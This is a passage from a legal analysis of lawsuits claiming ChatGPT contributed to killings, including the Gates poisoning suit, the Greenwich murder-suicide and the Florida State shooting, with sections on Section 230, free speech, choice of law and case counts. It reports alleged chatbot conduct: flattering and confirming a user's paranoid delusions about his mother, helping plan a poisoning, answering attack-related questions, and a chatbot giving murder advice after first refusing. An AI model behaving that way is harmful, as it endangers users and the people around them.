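Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as its provider.

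This makes the defence a poor fit for ChatGPT. ChatGPT, using a model that OpenAI had trained, wrote the sentence assuring Cheryl Gates that she was asking for the right reason. No third party wrote it, although OpenAI can say that a reply depends on the user's prompt and on other people's writing, which the model learned from.

Courts have not yet properly tested the Section 230 defence in a chatbot injury case. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that Conway did not address Section 230 in *Garcia*, but suggests that treating a chatbot as a product could weaken the defence. Recent rulings on older services have been mixed. In September 2026 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their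 complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Because other people had made those apps, the case was closer than the chatbot suits to what the law was written for.

On 9 June 2026, a California state judge refused to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Both companies had relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The law firm expects the law to remain unsettled until appeal courts rule, and warns that judges may treat language models differently from social media. That difference should help the plaintiffs on Section 230, since Meta and YouTube lost even though they mostly display what their users upload.

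### Free speech

The First Amendment is probably a more serious obstacle. It restricts damages awards as well as criminal penalties, and courts have often protected publishers and film-makers when someone imitated their work. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them even if no human wrote them.

In *Garcia*, Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage because, as Winston & Strawn recount, the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model should count as speech. She left them room to raise the argument again on a fuller record, so she did not rule that chatbots have no free speech protection. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting told a federal court in October 2026 that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to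 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on that argument has been reported.

A federal judge in California told social media companies in August 2026 that predictive algorithms that pick "interesting" content are not speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies were challenging a state law on children's feeds. Gates can use the decision against features that keep people talking, but it helps less with the replies themselves, because choosing a video expresses much less than writing a paragraph.

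Even protected speakers can be liable for helping with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court let the case continue. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to assist criminals. OpenAI would not concede that, and its rules forbid using ChatGPT to help commit crimes. But Gates alleges that ChatGPT tailored its advice to a particular victim, while the manual gave every reader the same advice.

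OpenAI's free speech and product liability defences are strong against different allegations. The free speech argument is weakest against the alleged help with poisoning and strongest for the conversations about the marriage, which consist largely of opinion and sympathy. The product liability defence is stronger for the information about poisons, which looks more like the contents of a book, than for the flattery and the use of memory, which are relatively easy to describe as design features. Gates can reduce this difficulty by concentrating on the missing safeguard, which is a design choice and is hard to describe as an opinion.

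### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI said the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had caused or contributed to his death, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. According to Lawler, the company cited terms of use that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for suicide or self-harm.

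*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* notes that the filing was OpenAI's first answer to that lawsuit. An answer does not ask the judge to throw out the claims, so it led to no early ruling on whether the defences work. The family's suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, where no decision on a demurrer has been reported either.

Misuse is a defence in California, but generally only when the maker could not have foreseen it. This is a problem for OpenAI, because a company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. The ban may still show that the user behaved wrongly, and a jury can take that into account when dividing the blame.

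The defence is even weaker in the Gates case. Cheryl Gates may have accepted OpenAI's terms, but her husband, who is suing, did not accept them on her behalf. Her alleged breach cannot be treated as his. It matters mainly as evidence that the fault was hers, which OpenAI could argue without any terms of use.

### North Carolina law and the division of blame

Gates sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but he lived in North Carolina and says he was injured there. The judge could therefore apply either state's law. If the two states' rules conflict and both states have a real interest in the outcome, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if the court did not use its law. The judge can make this choice separately for each issue.

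| Issue | California | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Available | Abolished by statute |
| Design claim | On the risk-benefit test, the maker must justify a design that caused injury | The plaintiff must prove that the maker acted unreasonably |
| Plaintiff's own carelessness | Reduces the damages | Usually defeats the claim |
| Another wrongdoer's share of the blame | Reduces what a defendant owes for pain and distress, but not for financial loss | Does not reduce what a defendant owes the plaintiff |
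| Punitive damages | No fixed cap | Three times the compensatory damages or $250,000, whichever is greater |

OpenAI has a respectable argument that North Carolina law should apply. In 2010 the California Supreme Court applied Oklahoma law to the claim of a man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma, although he was living in California when he fell ill and sued. The court gave great weight to a state's interest in setting the rules for what happens within its borders. Gates can answer that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in California, and that California has an interest in deterring dangerous design by local companies. OpenAI's terms of use specify California law for disputes with its users, but Gates is not bound by them because he did not agree to them.

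OpenAI has already argued for the place of injury in the Tumbler Ridge suits, which it wants moved to British Columbia. In a filing quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), it argues that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". That dispute is about which court should hear the case, not which law it should apply, but the same reasoning would easily apply to North Carolina.

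If North Carolina law governed the product claims, Gates could not claim strict liability and would have to prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably. He could still rely on much of the same evidence, including OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. AB 316 might not apply either, since it is a California law.

The division of blame could greatly affect how much OpenAI owes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a California jury awarded Gates $200,000 for financial losses and $800,000 for pain and distress, and put 80% of the blame on his wife and 20% on OpenAI. The jury could assign her a share even though Gates has not sued her in this case. OpenAI would be liable for all of the financial losses and a fifth of the rest, a total of $360,000. Under North Carolina's rules, Gates could collect the full $1 million from OpenAI, which would then be unlikely to recover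 much of it from her.

North Carolina law would not favor OpenAI on every point. Apart from removing strict liability, its main advantage for OpenAI is its rule on a plaintiff's own carelessness. If Gates suspected his drinks in July 2025, as one account of the lawsuit reports, OpenAI could argue that he was careless to keep drinking them in August. A jury that agreed would reduce his damages under California law, but under North Carolina law the same finding could end his negligence claim over the August poisoning.

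## The suits over the Greenwich and Florida State killings

Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's fears and then helped her plan to poison him. The suits over the Greenwich and Florida State killings each focus mostly on one of these two kinds of allegation. The suits from Greenwich, Connecticut, concern a man's motive for killing his mother. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. The Florida State suit is mainly about the means. A widow says ChatGPT answered a student's practical questions before he shot people on campus.

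### A mother and son in Greenwich

Suzanne Adams, 83, shared a house in Old Greenwich with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. The state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*. Some accounts date the deaths to 5 August. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* gives 3 August and reports that police found the bodies two days later, when a neighbour asked them to check on the house. That delay probably explains the difference.

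Both dates fall before 7 August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The Greenwich plaintiffs can therefore blame GPT-4o much more easily than Gates can.

Soelberg's mental health declined from 2018, years before ChatGPT existed, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate. The firm writes that he also divorced, drank unsafely and showed suicidal behaviour. Greenwich police arrested him in 2019 after a report that he was ramming parked cars, one of which belonged to someone with a protective order against him. They arrested him again in February 2025 for drink-driving, among other things.

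OpenAI can use this history to argue that he was already ill and sometimes dangerous. But he had lived with his mother since about 2019, and the plaintiffs can ask what changed in 2025. They can also argue that a company with hundreds of millions of users has to expect some of them to be seriously ill.

### The videos Soelberg posted

Soelberg recorded dozens of videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT and posted them online. The videos run to several hours, and much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from them. In *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe replies that told him he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him, and that he had a divine purpose. He and the chatbot also professed love for each other.

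The plaintiffs quote many such replies. "Erik, you're not crazy," ChatGPT wrote, according to Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*. In another reply, it allegedly told him he was "100% being monitored and targeted". Adams's estate says ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and told him that an Uber Eats driver, several police officers and a woman he had dated once were enemies.

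Two of the alleged exchanges concern his mother. When a blinking printer in her home office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly wrote that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device that she knew about. He also wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him with drugs through his car's vents, and ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

Soelberg himself made the accusation about the car, but it is less clear who first described the printer as a spying device. In Courthouse News's account of the complaint, ChatGPT seems to have suggested the idea, whereas Collins and colleagues describe it as Soelberg's belief, which ChatGPT affirmed. If the idea came from ChatGPT, it gave a paranoid man a new reason to suspect his mother, which would be considerably worse than agreeing with him.

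Collins and colleagues report that his public chats contain no specific conversation about killing Adams or himself. The estate nevertheless alleges that he stabbed himself at ChatGPT's urging, hoping to join it in an afterlife. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that allegation without the rest of the chat log.

The estate also claims that ChatGPT never suggested Soelberg see a mental health professional. Its lawyers cannot know this from the videos, because Soelberg chose what to film. He was collecting proof of a conspiracy and had little reason to post replies that questioned it. The videos are still good evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed his delusions.

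### Two estates, two courts

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. The complaint was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. Adams never used ChatGPT, and Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer, told The Independent that the estate would hold OpenAI accountable for risks to the public as well as to its users.

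The bank claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. It alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to challenge users' false premises, and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved "imminent real-world harm". This may be the most useful allegation in the complaint, because the estate could prove it from OpenAI's internal documents even without the full chat log. The estate would still have to show that the instruction affected the replies Soelberg received.

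The bank also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. It accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety tests short. This was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claim depends on what Microsoft knew and how much control it had over the release. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims against Google proceed because Google had allegedly helped to integrate its models into the product. Approving a partner's release is a less direct contribution, unless Microsoft could have stopped it.

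Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, separately sued OpenAI and Altman, but not Microsoft, in San Francisco's federal court on 29 December, on nearly the same grounds. She presents Soelberg as a victim of ChatGPT and concentrates on his suicide, but also alleges that he would not have killed his mother without his "relationship" with the chatbot. The two suits may partly benefit the same people, because Soelberg's children are Adams's grandchildren.

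Lyons has one clear advantage over the bank because her claim concerns harm to the person who used the product. But jurors may not want to award money to the estate of a man who killed his mother. She also argues that ChatGPT already took preventive steps on other sensitive subjects, such as ending the conversation or encouraging the user to seek help, and that OpenAI could have extended those steps to delusions.

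OpenAI moved unsuccessfully in March 2026 to dismiss or pause Emily Lyons's case. It argued that two suits over the same events would waste the courts' time and settle the dispute piecemeal, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Lyons's lawyers replied that the suits were distinct, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

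Judge Seeborg's reasoning in April matters more for other homicide-related suits than the result does. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he distinguished between encouraging delusions that lead a user to harm others and encouraging those that lead to self-harm. A model might do one without the other, and OpenAI might have known about only one of the risks, which would affect the claim that it failed to warn.

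That distinction could hurt Adams's estate. Lyons can look for evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot might endanger suicidal users, but the bank needs evidence that OpenAI foresaw danger to the people around them. The best place to find that evidence is probably OpenAI's own research and safety tests.

OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and described its work on recognising distress, but did not address the allegations. It did not address them in its March motion either, so it has not publicly explained the replies in Soelberg's public videos.

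### The rest of Soelberg's log

Adams's estate asked OpenAI for the complete chats. The estate says OpenAI refused, citing confidentiality, and its lawyers call this part of a "pattern and practice of concealment". OpenAI had some basis for refusing, since the account belonged to Soelberg and the request came from someone else's estate. But Soelberg is dead, and he had already published hours of the same conversations. His own estate has a better claim to the chats and can use its suit to demand them.

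In the Doe case, Judge Kahn of the same San Francisco court has since ordered OpenAI to give the alleged stalker's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Edelson represents both Doe and Adams's estate, so he will presumably cite the order. OpenAI can answer that Doe, unlike Adams's estate, was in danger at the time.

The bank could not easily press the point in early 2026, because its suit was on hold. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy placed it in a coordinated proceeding with 11 other suits against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) stayed all of them until a judge was assigned to run the proceeding. Until then, it also barred motions over exchanging evidence, so the bank couldn't ask a judge to force OpenAI to comply with its requests. The parties still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith.

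OpenAI supported the coordination, while the bank and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The lawyers who proposed it argued that one judge should handle the suits because they involved the same product and the same defendants, who would probably raise the same defences. Coordination is sensible for questions such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but it fits the Adams suit less well. The original petition concerned people whom ChatGPT had allegedly harmed as users, and a ruling on OpenAI's duty to them might not settle its duty to Adams.

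No ruling on the merits of either Greenwich suit is publicly known. Hagens Berman lists the Lyons case as active and names William Orrick as the assigned judge, so the case may have passed to him since Seeborg's decision.

### The shooting at Florida State

In April 2025 a gunman walked in and out of buildings at Florida State University in Tallahassee, firing a handgun. He killed Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old father of two who worked for the university's food supplier, and Robert Morales, a 57-year-old campus dining coordinator. Six other people were wounded. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty.

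Florida officials reviewed chats between ChatGPT and an account linked to Ikner. Prosecutors believe that ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on the time and place of an attack, according to WDEF's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (2026). A court would have to look at what he asked and how he asked it to judge whether "advised" is a fair description.

The most detailed public account comes from two civil complaints. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida on 10 May 2026. Three weeks later the state filed its *Complaint* (2026), which covers many alleged harms and discusses the shooting in a few paragraphs. According to the complaints, Ikner discussed Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing with ChatGPT. He asked how many deaths would bring an attack national attention and when the student union was busiest.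 Less than a day before the shooting, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at Florida State. The state also alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate the gun minutes before he started firing.

The state's lawyers draw on Joshi's complaint for their description of the chats, even though the attorney general's office had reviewed the logs itself. The two accounts are therefore not independent, and the state's complaint could repeat any error or selective quotation in hers.

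Most of the questions could be innocent. Students ask when the union is busy, history students ask about bombings, and gun owners ask how their guns work. Joshi argues that together the questions were a warning. The one about a shooting at the gunman's own university is the hardest for OpenAI to explain, since by then the earlier questions would have looked much less innocent. It was still a question rather than a threat, and someone afraid of a shooting could have asked it.

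One of the quoted answers also doesn't match the attack well. When Ikner asked about the student union, ChatGPT mentioned Friday evenings, but the shooting took place shortly before lunch, according to PBS. Other parts of the reply may have covered lunchtimes, and the location did match. But Joshi has to show that ChatGPT's help made a difference, and an answer that the gunman did not follow is weak evidence of that. The alleged exchange about the gun is much stronger evidence because it came minutes before the shooting and concerned the weapon in his hands.

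Joshi said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. To support that claim, she will need examples from before April 2025. The killings in Greenwich and Tumbler Ridge came later, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI should have expected when Ikner was using ChatGPT.

Unlike in its statement on Greenwich, OpenAI addressed the allegations directly, replying that ChatGPT gave factual, publicly available answers. The company did not deny that the exchanges took place, but it disputed their significance. OpenAI and Joshi argued over the company's legal defences in the autumn, and no decision on them has been reported.

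When Joshi sued, PBS mentioned no other suit, either by people hurt in the shooting or by Morales's family, and the state's account of the chats cites only Joshi's. More suits may follow, since Florida generally allows two years for a wrongful death claim, which would give the Morales family until April 2027.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after his office reviewed the chats. He told reporters that ChatGPT had given Ikner "significant advice" and that "if ChatGPT were a person" it would face murder charges, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

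Uthmeier was relying on Florida's law on aiding and abetting, which treats a person who helps with a crime like the person who commits it. His comparison leaves out the hardest part of such a case, which is that the helper must normally intend the crime to happen. A shopkeeper who sells a gun without knowing the buyer's plan is not a murderer. Prosecutors can't charge a computer program, so they would have to charge OpenAI or one of its employees. The logs of what ChatGPT wrote do not show what any employee knew or wanted.

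Prosecutors could instead try a charge based on extreme carelessness, which would require evidence that people at OpenAI knew ChatGPT might help someone carry out an attack and disregarded the danger. Unlike Joshi, they would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. OpenAI is not known to have been charged. If the documents uncovered by the investigation become public, they may matter more than any prosecution.

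The state's civil suit avoids much of this difficulty. Uthmeier's office filed it on 1 June 2026 under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The office also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable when they knew it was neither. A court could find the advertising deceptive without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. The shooting is only one of the examples in the complaint, which also links ChatGPT to the deaths of two graduate students at the University of South Florida in 2026.

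Ikner's criminal trial will not begin until June 2027, more than two years after the shooting (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. They could use the chats to show that he planned the attack, because first-degree murder usually requires premeditation. Evidence of planning would also help OpenAI, which wants to present the crime as his own decision. Ikner's lawyers might argue at sentencing that ChatGPT had influenced him, and Joshi could use that argument in her suit. Until the criminal case ends, Ikner has good reason not to answer questions in Joshi's suit.

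### Confirming beliefs and helping with plans

The two kinds of allegation need different evidence. To show that ChatGPT strengthened a killer's motive, a plaintiff has to trace his beliefs over months and separate ChatGPT's influence from illness, drink and family history. An expert can do some of this with a complete log. Showing that ChatGPT helped with a plan is simpler, because a plaintiff can compare its answers with what the attacker did. The two may not match, however, as with the Friday evenings.

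OpenAI's defences also differ between the two cases. It can argue that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere, but it can't argue that Soelberg would have read in a reference book that his mother's printer was spying on him. But Soelberg's public chats contain no plan for violence, so OpenAI can argue more convincingly in his case that it had no warning of a killing.

For the same reason, a safeguard that might have worked in one case could have failed in the other. Software that looks for planned attacks might have caught Ikner's last questions, but would have found little in the chats that Soelberg posted. ChatGPT would have responded better to Soelberg if it had stopped agreeing with him and urged him to see a doctor, but that would probably have made little difference to a user who asked short factual questions and wanted no sympathy.

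Gates alleges both kinds of contribution.

| | Greenwich | Florida State | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's alleged part | Confirmed delusions about the victim | Answered practical questions | Reinforced fears and helped with a plan |
| The user | Dead | Awaiting trial | Alive, with no charges pending |
| The victims | One dead | Two dead, six wounded | One survivor |
| Chats in public view | Videos that the user posted | Extracts in two complaints | Screenshots that the plaintiff chose |
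| People known to have seen more | OpenAI | OpenAI and Florida officials | OpenAI, police and James Gates |
| Evidence of the crime | Medical examiner's findings | Criminal trial due in June 2027 | Prosecutors found too little to proceed |

Gates has a weaker case than the Greenwich plaintiffs on the claim that ChatGPT reinforced a user's fears. Soelberg believed that he had divine powers and that enemies had put computer chips in his brain. A jury can see, without inside knowledge of his family, that ChatGPT should not have agreed with him. According to Law360's summary of the Gates complaint, Cheryl Gates feared that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Some wives are right to fear those things, so her husband has to persuade a jury that her fears were false and that ChatGPT had enough information to treat them with more caution.

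The Gates lawsuit has the stronger allegations of practical help. Ikner's reported questions were mostly general, and so were the answers. ChatGPT allegedly gave Cheryl Gates a plan designed for a particular man, whom she had discussed with it for months.

The two halves of the Gates case may also undermine each other. If ChatGPT had convinced Cheryl Gates that her husband might poison her, her questions about poison would look more like those of a frightened woman, giving OpenAI less reason to suspect a crime. But if the questions were plainly those of a poisoner, the jury may conclude that she had already made up her mind and that the flattery mattered little. Gates can reconcile the two by arguing that his wife's fear turned into a plan over time. He then needs to show from the log roughly when that happened and how ChatGPT responded.

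Because Gates survived, he can testify about his symptoms, his drinks and his marriage, including whether he was spying on his wife or hiding money from her. Adams cannot respond to what her son and ChatGPT wrote about her. But OpenAI's lawyers can cross-examine Gates, including about his wife's accusations of domestic violence. He also took no part in the chats, so he cannot say how they affected Cheryl Gates. She could, if she were willing to testify. Soelberg is dead, so both Greenwich estates have to reconstruct his thinking from what he typed.

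The biggest difference is that no court or prosecutor has established a crime against Gates, so he has to prove the poisoning first. The Greenwich plaintiffs can begin with a killing that nobody disputes and argue about ChatGPT's part in it. Joshi can begin with two deaths, and a conviction in 2027 would settle who caused them. Gates does have his wife's handwritten note, and no comparable document is public in either of the other cases. But the note connects the chatbot only to a plan, not to a poisoning.

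## What the count of ten includes

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Guide reported the Gates lawsuit under a headline that called it "the 10th homicide" in under two years in which ChatGPT was accused of helping. Because James Gates is alive, the headline can refer to at most nine homicides and one alleged attempt. It doesn't list the other nine cases or give a rule for choosing them.

The article's two-year limit goes back to November 2024. The earliest killing with a known link to ChatGPT took place in Readfield, Maine, in February 2025, so the count could have started with that case. The table is a reconstruction from court filings, statements by police and prosecutors, and news reports, and Tom's Guide may have used a different list. It covers cases since November 2024 in which somebody has publicly connected ChatGPT with the killing or attempted killing of another person.

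| Date and place | Victims | ChatGPT's alleged part | Who makes the connection | Civil suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Readfield, Maine | One dead, one assaulted | Heavy use by a man with psychosis | Psychologists testifying in court | None known |
| April 2025, Florida State University | Two dead, six wounded | Answered practical questions | A widow, prosecutors and the state | Yes, by the widow and the state |
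| June to September 2025, Charlotte, North Carolina | One survivor | Reinforced fears and helped with a plan | James Gates | Yes |
| August 2025, Greenwich, Connecticut | One dead | Confirmed delusions | Estates of the victim and the killer | Yes, two |
| January and February 2026, Seoul | Two dead, one survivor | Answered questions about drugs | Police and prosecutors | None known |
| February 2026, Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia | Eight dead, 27 injured | Encouraged and advised the attacker | Families, survivors and the province | Yes, 37 private suits and one by the province |
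| April 2026, University of South Florida | Two dead | Received questions about disposing of a body | Prosecutors and the state | Only as an example in Florida's suit |
| August 2026, Acton, Massachusetts | Two dead | Helped to write stories about killing a family | A prosecutor | None known |

### Cases known only from criminal proceedings

On 11 August 2026, police in Acton found a 45-year-old woman and her 14-year-old son dead at home after a tutor could not get in. The next morning, officers in a neighbouring town found her other son, aged 17, in her car. Prosecutors charged him with two murders, and he has pleaded not guilty. Marian Ryan, the district attorney, told reporters that he had been using "the internet and ChatGPT" to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*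 (2026). She compared the stories to Gothic novels.

In the remarks that CP24 quotes, Ryan described the boy's behaviour but did not allege that ChatGPT urged him on or told him how to kill anyone. The boy's father told police that his son had had behavioural problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him, so they were already afraid of what he might do. The stories may have been another symptom of the same problems. Writing them with ChatGPT may also have made the idea of killing more real to him, but only the chats and a psychiatric assessment could support that.

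The South Korean case is closer to what Gates alleges. Landymore's *A Serial Killer Used ChatGPT to Plan Murders, Police Say* reported that investigators in Seoul accused Kim So-young, a 21-year-old woman, of killing two men with drinks that contained a prescription drug, and said she had first asked ChatGPT about the risks. Prosecutors allege that an earlier victim survived after two days in a coma, and that Kim then asked ChatGPT more questions. Her lawyers say the deaths were accidents. Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders*, a mocking opinion piece that draws partly on NBC News, reported in May 2026 that her trial would begin in June.

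In the Seoul case, two people had died and a man had been in a coma, and prosecutors used the chats to show what Kim knew. A lawyer for one victim's family told NBC that without the chats it would be hard to prove that Kim intended to kill. In Charlotte, police had chats and a note that pointed to a plan, but prosecutors could not prove that anybody had put anything in a drink.

The logs can be used this way even if ChatGPT did nothing wrong. If Kim asked whether something was dangerous and ChatGPT correctly said that it was, the answer would help prove her intent, and it would also be the warning an innocent user needed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies the case as misuse and lists a human as the main cause. "Abetting" would be fair only if ChatGPT helped her after her purpose had become clear. The published accounts cover her questions in much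 more detail than ChatGPT's answers.

In Readfield, a man killed his wife and assaulted his mother in February 2025. Forensic psychologists, who made the connection with ChatGPT, later testified that he had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491*. He had reportedly been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife was part machine. People in a manic episode often sleep little and pursue one activity obsessively, so his illness could have caused the heavy use. Nobody is known to have published ChatGPT's replies to him, which would show whether it agreed with him about his wife, as it allegedly agreed with Soelberg about his mother.

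In the University of South Florida case, prosecutors say a man accused of killing his roommate and the roommate's friend asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body before the two students disappeared. The students' families are not known to have sued, but Florida cites the deaths in its own civil suit against OpenAI. The timing of the question matters because both students were still alive when ChatGPT could have refused to answer and OpenAI could have alerted someone.

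### Which rule gives ten

Seven of the eight incidents were fatal, and Gates's case brings the number of fatal incidents to eight. The count would reach ten if the two deaths in Seoul, which happened on different dates, were treated as separate homicides and one borderline case were added. Jezebel mentions one candidate, a former American football player who told ChatGPT that "a friend" needed advice about an unresponsive person. ChatGPT could hardly have helped to cause an injury that had already happened, although advice on a cover-up would be a serious failure of another kind. Another candidate is the bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Police said the bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms, but the only person who died was the bomber, who had shot himself.

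Either addition brings the total to ten, and a loose enough counting rule can produce several different lists of ten, so the match is weak evidence. Tom's Guide may also have counted a killing that is missing from the table.

The ten in the headline is almost certainly not a count of deaths. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, bringing the total killed in these cases to 14 by the end of February 2026, more than eight months before the headline.

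| Rule of counting | Total |
|---|---|
| Fatal incidents over which survivors, relatives or an estate have sued OpenAI | 3 |
| Fatal incidents | 7 |
| Fatal incidents and the alleged attempt on James Gates | 8 |
| Victims killed | 18 |
| Private suits over a killing or an alleged attempt | 41 |
| Victims killed or hurt, including Gates | 54 |

The death toll leaves out Soelberg and Van Rootselaar, who killed themselves. The last figure, 54, is the least certain because half of it is the 27 people injured at Tumbler Ridge. A New York Times summary posted by Edelson (2026) mentions only two surviving pupils who were shot, so most of the 27 were presumably hurt in other ways. Without the other 25, the total is 29.

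The total also depends on what ChatGPT allegedly did. Plaintiffs allege encouragement in three fatal incidents (Greenwich, Tumbler Ridge and Florida State) and one alleged attempt (the Gates case). In the Florida State case, the widow's lawyers say ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged Ikner's delusions", as quoted by Jezebel, as well as answering his questions. The public accounts of the Seoul, South Florida and Acton cases mostly concern what users typed. If typing a question or a story is enough for a case to count, the total could include any killing by someone who had ever looked something up.

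Limiting the count to ChatGPT excludes at least one killing that has led to a conviction. Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in Wales, researched murder methods with DeepSeek's chatbot before killing his mother in October 2025, and a court sentenced him to life imprisonment. The chatbot gave advice after first refusing, according to the OECD's *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales* (2026). The case is relevant to whether chatbots in general help killers, but not to whether GPT-4o was unusually dangerous.

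### More than 50 lawsuits, most of them over one attack

There are many more lawsuits than killings, and their number is easier to check because each suit has a case number. *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists eight product liability suits against OpenAI as of early November 2025, seven of them filed on a single day. By 4 September 2026, Dupré counted more than 50 suits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, injury or death.

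Most of that growth came from Tumbler Ridge. Victims of that attack and their families had filed 37 suits by then, including 30 in the first days of September, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). Each injured person has a separate claim, so the plaintiffs were not padding the total, but the lawyers chose when to file. In April they announced that they would bring over two dozen cases "in waves" (Daily Tribune, 2026). They also said the American suits would supersede one that a wounded girl's family had already filed in Canada, so a worldwide count could easily include that family twice.

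OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports more than 30 suits before the September wave, but subtracting that wave from Dupré's total leaves a little over 20. The figures probably differ because OPB included suits against other AI companies, while Dupré counted only those against OpenAI.

The 41 private suits over killings or alleged attempts concern four incidents: 37 are over Tumbler Ridge, two are over Greenwich, one is over Florida State, and one is the Gates suit. Most of the remaining suits in Dupré's total concern suicide or other harm to the people who used ChatGPT. The figure of "more than 50 suits" therefore measures something different from the count of ten, and is not a count of people whom ChatGPT allegedly helped to kill.

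The total has since risen above 60. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also allege, among many other allegations, that it helps users plan violent attacks. Another is a proposed class action about the collection of children's data. The other four are private suits over alleged harm from OpenAI's products.

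One of those four is the Gates suit, which Bernard and Hendrix date to 14 October. News reports give 5 November as the filing date; Hindustan Times, for example, published on 9 November that Gates had filed "on Thursday". The later date cannot be right, because Bernard and Hendrix published their list, with a copy of the complaint, on 18 October. Gates's lawyers probably filed in October and publicised the suit three weeks later. The earlier date does not affect his claims, but a tally based on news reports would put the case in the wrong month and might count it twice.

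### What the number can show

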